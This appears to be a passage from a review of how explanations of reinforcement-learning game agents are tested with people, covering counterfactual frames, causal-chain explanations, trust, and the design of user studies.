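1. *Write the explanation as a prediction about actions, and state what would refute it.* If the ghost is the reason, the agent should take the short route when the ghost is far away. It should also avoid other short routes when a ghost is near them.
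2. *Change the state of the game, not the picture.* If the game does not allow this, edit the pixels to look like a state that could occur.
3. *Look for side effects.* Deleting the ghost also changes the number of ghosts, so move it to a distant corner as well and compare the results.
4. *Add a change that should make no difference*, such as removing a pill far from both routes. If this also changes the agent's route, the agent may be reacting to any unfamiliar screen.
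5. *Repeat the test from many starting positions*, with unaltered runs for comparison, and record the agent's actions.

If the agent has memory, each test should start from a fresh copy of the game and the agent, because earlier interventions may affect the agent's later choices. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions do not work well on these agents.

Explanations about purpose are harder to test. If an agent builds supply depots to support more soldiers, it should stop once it has enough depots. But an agent that had merely learned to build three depots and stop would also pass this test. A more direct test would change the rules so that soldiers no longer need depots. A trained agent with a fixed policy may keep building them anyway, whatever made them worthwhile during training, so the experimenter would have to train a new agent under the changed rules and see whether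 it still builds depots.

### Spotting a faulty agent

Human studies differ mainly in the task participants are given. Olson and colleagues asked 60 non-experts in machine learning to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship, but both agents scored about the same.

Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then studied ten frames from each agent, each paired with a counterfactual frame and coloured highlights, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to focus on. After seeing a chart of their ticks, they answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactual frames, and the other half saw the nearest recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently.

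| Explanation | Found the faulty agent: before, after | Named the exact fault: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57%, 90% | 0%, 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63%, 47% | 0%, 17% |

A random guess would identify both the agent and the fault 12.5 per cent of the time, so the real frames helped little with the diagnosis. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between these frames and the original. Practice alone probably does not explain the improvement with generated frames, because the group that saw real frames had the same practice and did not improve.

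The paper contradicts itself about the group that saw real frames. One passage states that both kinds of explanation made people significantly better at finding the faulty agent. But its table shows that correct answers in this group fell from 19 to 14 out of 30, and another passage gives a p-value of 0.14 for this change. A change that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it is only weak evidence that the real frames misled people. The difference between the groups afterwards, 27 correct answers against 14, is much more convincing.

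The comparison had another weakness. Olson and colleagues set the constant λ, which controls how much the generated frames change, to 50 for most agents. They used 100 for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see. Someone testing two unfamiliar agents would not know which one needed the higher setting.

For this task, the generated frames only had to be right about what the agent ignores. They looked less real than actual frames in a separate study, where 30 people rated how real various frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified generator 1.93. The generated frames also changed the actions of these two agents no more often than chance. Huber and colleagues suggest that people could still find the fault because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's frames while other objects did.

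### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested causal-chain explanations on 120 people, split evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always chose "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

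| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain, abstract version | 10.90 |
| Causal chain, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Which variables an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None, only the video | 8.53 |

Only the abstract version did significantly better than the two baselines in the last two rows. The detailed version, which broke the agent's actions into smaller steps, was not significantly better than either baseline, nor significantly worse than the abstract version. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. With this scoring, people who saw the abstract explanations predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, and those who saw only the video predicted about 4.2. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the clips that required them to combine causal chains from different examples. Previous experience with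 StarCraft II made no significant difference.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up that adds later actions to the explanation, tested 90 people on three scenarios: fighting an opponent, search and rescue, and building something with a person. Participants again predicted the agent's actions and rated the explanations. The new explanations led to better results than two baselines.

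Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER's counterfactuals, which are reachable states, with those of GANterfactual-RL in the dragon game. They analysed the answers of 121 people, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks. Participants studied ten states with counterfactuals for each of two agents, then predicted each agent's action in ten more states without help. They were right 76.2 per cent of the time with RACCER and 70.9 per cent with GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct answer in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much either method helped.

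*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect. Participants saw part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the proposed explanations as with two other kinds of generated explanation or none. If half the predictions would otherwise have been right, raising the odds fourfold would make 80 per cent right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the proposed explanations and those written by human experts. Participants also marked any factual errors or faulty reasoning before predicting again, which encourages them to question the explanation.

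Asking people to predict an agent's actions does not suit every agent. Olson and colleagues avoided this task because an earlier study had found that people given explanations sometimes predicted worse than chance. A successful agent may play in ways that make little sense even to a person who has correctly understood what it attends to.

### Naming an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues asked people to describe an agent's overall strategy. They used three Pac-Man agents, one trained to earn points in the usual way, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five states and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Participants earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pac-Man didn't affect the score.

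The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with frames from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Choosing one of the five other objects at random for each agent would give an average of 0.6, so people who saw only the states had learned little. Huber and colleagues had predicted that the older method's frames would mislead people because those frames rarely changed the agent's action, but people who saw them scored higher than people who saw no explanations.

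Each group began with 30 people, but the analysis included all 30 in the group without explanations, 28 in the group with the older method and only 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. One rule excluded anyone who looked at no counterfactuals, so it could apply only to the two groups that had them. It may therefore have removed careless participants from those groups but not from the group without explanations. This is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the GANterfactual-RL group would have averaged about 1.3 even if all seven missing people had scored 0.

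Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, then asked people to rank each agent's preferences. Some participants saw COViz, which shows where the car would have gone after its second-choice action. Others saw reward decomposition, which uses bars to divide the agent's expected return for an action among the three kinds of reward. Another group saw both. In two studies, people did better with both than with either alone. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the bars show why the agent prefers an action and the paths show what follows from it. They cite an earlier study of a strategy game in which only people given both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than those given no explanation.

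### Better understanding without more trust

The next table shows what else three of these studies measured.

| Explanation tested | Effect on understanding | Trust or choice of agent | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal chains | Better predictions than with either baseline | No significant difference in trust | Better than variable-based explanations on three of four ratings |
| GANterfactual-RL | Better at naming strategies than without explanations | No significant difference in choosing an agent | No higher than without explanations |
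| RACCER | Better predictions than with GANterfactual-RL | 53% correct choices, against 59% with GANterfactual-RL; not significant | Higher for usefulness, detail and completeness |

Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to increase trust. They suggest that people may need to interact with an agent for longer, or that this agent didn't deserve trust as a StarCraft II player. In the second case the result would be a good one, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable. An explanation that reveals a fault should lower trust in the agent, and the participants who succeeded in the Space Invaders study were those who learned which agent to distrust.

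Huber and colleagues therefore measured trust through choices. Participants decided which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. To choose well, they had to know each agent's strategy and how well it works for the given goal. The ghost-avoiding agent survived for about 6,490 steps but scored 944 points, while the agent with the usual reward survived for only 708 steps and scored 2,036, because eating vulnerable ghosts earns so many points. People often assume that an agent that survives longer also scores more, so a participant could describe both agents correctly and still choose the wrong one. An explanation meant to support this choice would have to show the results of each strategy as well as the strategy itself.

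Gajcin and Dusparic asked participants a simpler question: which agent to use to save costs and which to finish quickly. Participants were still right only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Although they could predict single actions, they evidently did not clearly understand how the agents differed.

People can understand an agent better and still be less satisfied. In the Pac-Man study, people who saw the older method's frames were better at naming the strategies than people who saw no explanations, but their average satisfaction was lower (3.20 against 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5). Huber and colleagues think that interpreting the frames took extra effort, and participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual flaws. In the StarCraft II study, people who had seen the abstract causal chains made better predictions than the other groups but did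 not rate their own understanding significantly higher.

Ratings cannot replace a test of understanding, because people can feel able to anticipate an agent's next move and still predict it wrongly. In the user study for *CausalXRL*, participants rated their agreement that the explanations had helped them understand the agents (4.63 on average) and that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves (4.00 on average). The paper presents these and similar ratings as signs of effective explanations and strong trust. *Distal Explanations* makes a similar point about an earlier study of people working with robots. Participants reported their own trust, so the study could not show whether it had risen because they understood the robots better.

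### Designing a study

The task people are given should have a right answer that comes from the agent, such as the action it took next or a fault that the researcher planted. The reward used in training is less reliable because the agent may have learned something else, so the researcher should confirm the agent's preferences by watching it play. Some explanations are themselves simpler policies that imitate the agent. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to work out an agent's action from such a policy. If the right answer also comes from the simpler policy, the task tests only whether people can read that policy. If it comes from the original agent, a wrong answer may be due to poor imitation. Researchers can separate these problems by scoring people's answers against both policies.

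In a user study, one comparison group should see the same states for the same time without explanations, and another should see the best existing explanation. In Space Invaders, the nearest recorded frames were a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they didn't help people find the faulty agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly divided 70 people between a group with explanations and one without, and measured how well they recognised the causes of an agent's failures separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. An additional group could see explanations taken from a different agent. If these people become just as confident, the explanations are persuasive whether or not they are true.

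Researchers should use a fixed rule to choose the states that participants see, because if they pick by hand they may favour states with clear explanations. Olson and colleagues selected frames with a rule based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how undecided the agent is, and kept the frames more than ten steps apart. Huber and colleagues used a published algorithm that selects varied states in which the choice of action matters greatly. In the dragon game, the same algorithm chose mostly states in which the agent should shoot, so Gajcin and Dusparic adjusted it to include a wider range. The rule should also determine which counterfactual action to explain. Olson and colleagues always used the action that required the largest change, which made the generated frames easier to interpret than those for a typical question.

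Researchers should register the hypotheses, the main measure and the exclusion rules before collecting data, as Huber and colleagues did. They should exclude participants only for reasons that could apply in every group, such as failing a quiz about the game, and should also repeat the analysis with everyone included. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. Studies of this size often miss smaller effects, so their results on trust and choice do not show that explanations have no effect on either.

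Researchers should check every explanation against the agent before showing it to anyone. This means measuring the validity of counterfactual states and testing the arrows in causal chains by changing one variable at a time. Researchers should keep false explanations in the study, because users would encounter them too, but report the results for true and false explanations separately. If people predict the agent's actions better after true explanations but trust false ones just as much, the method needs a way to warn users when an explanation has failed the check.
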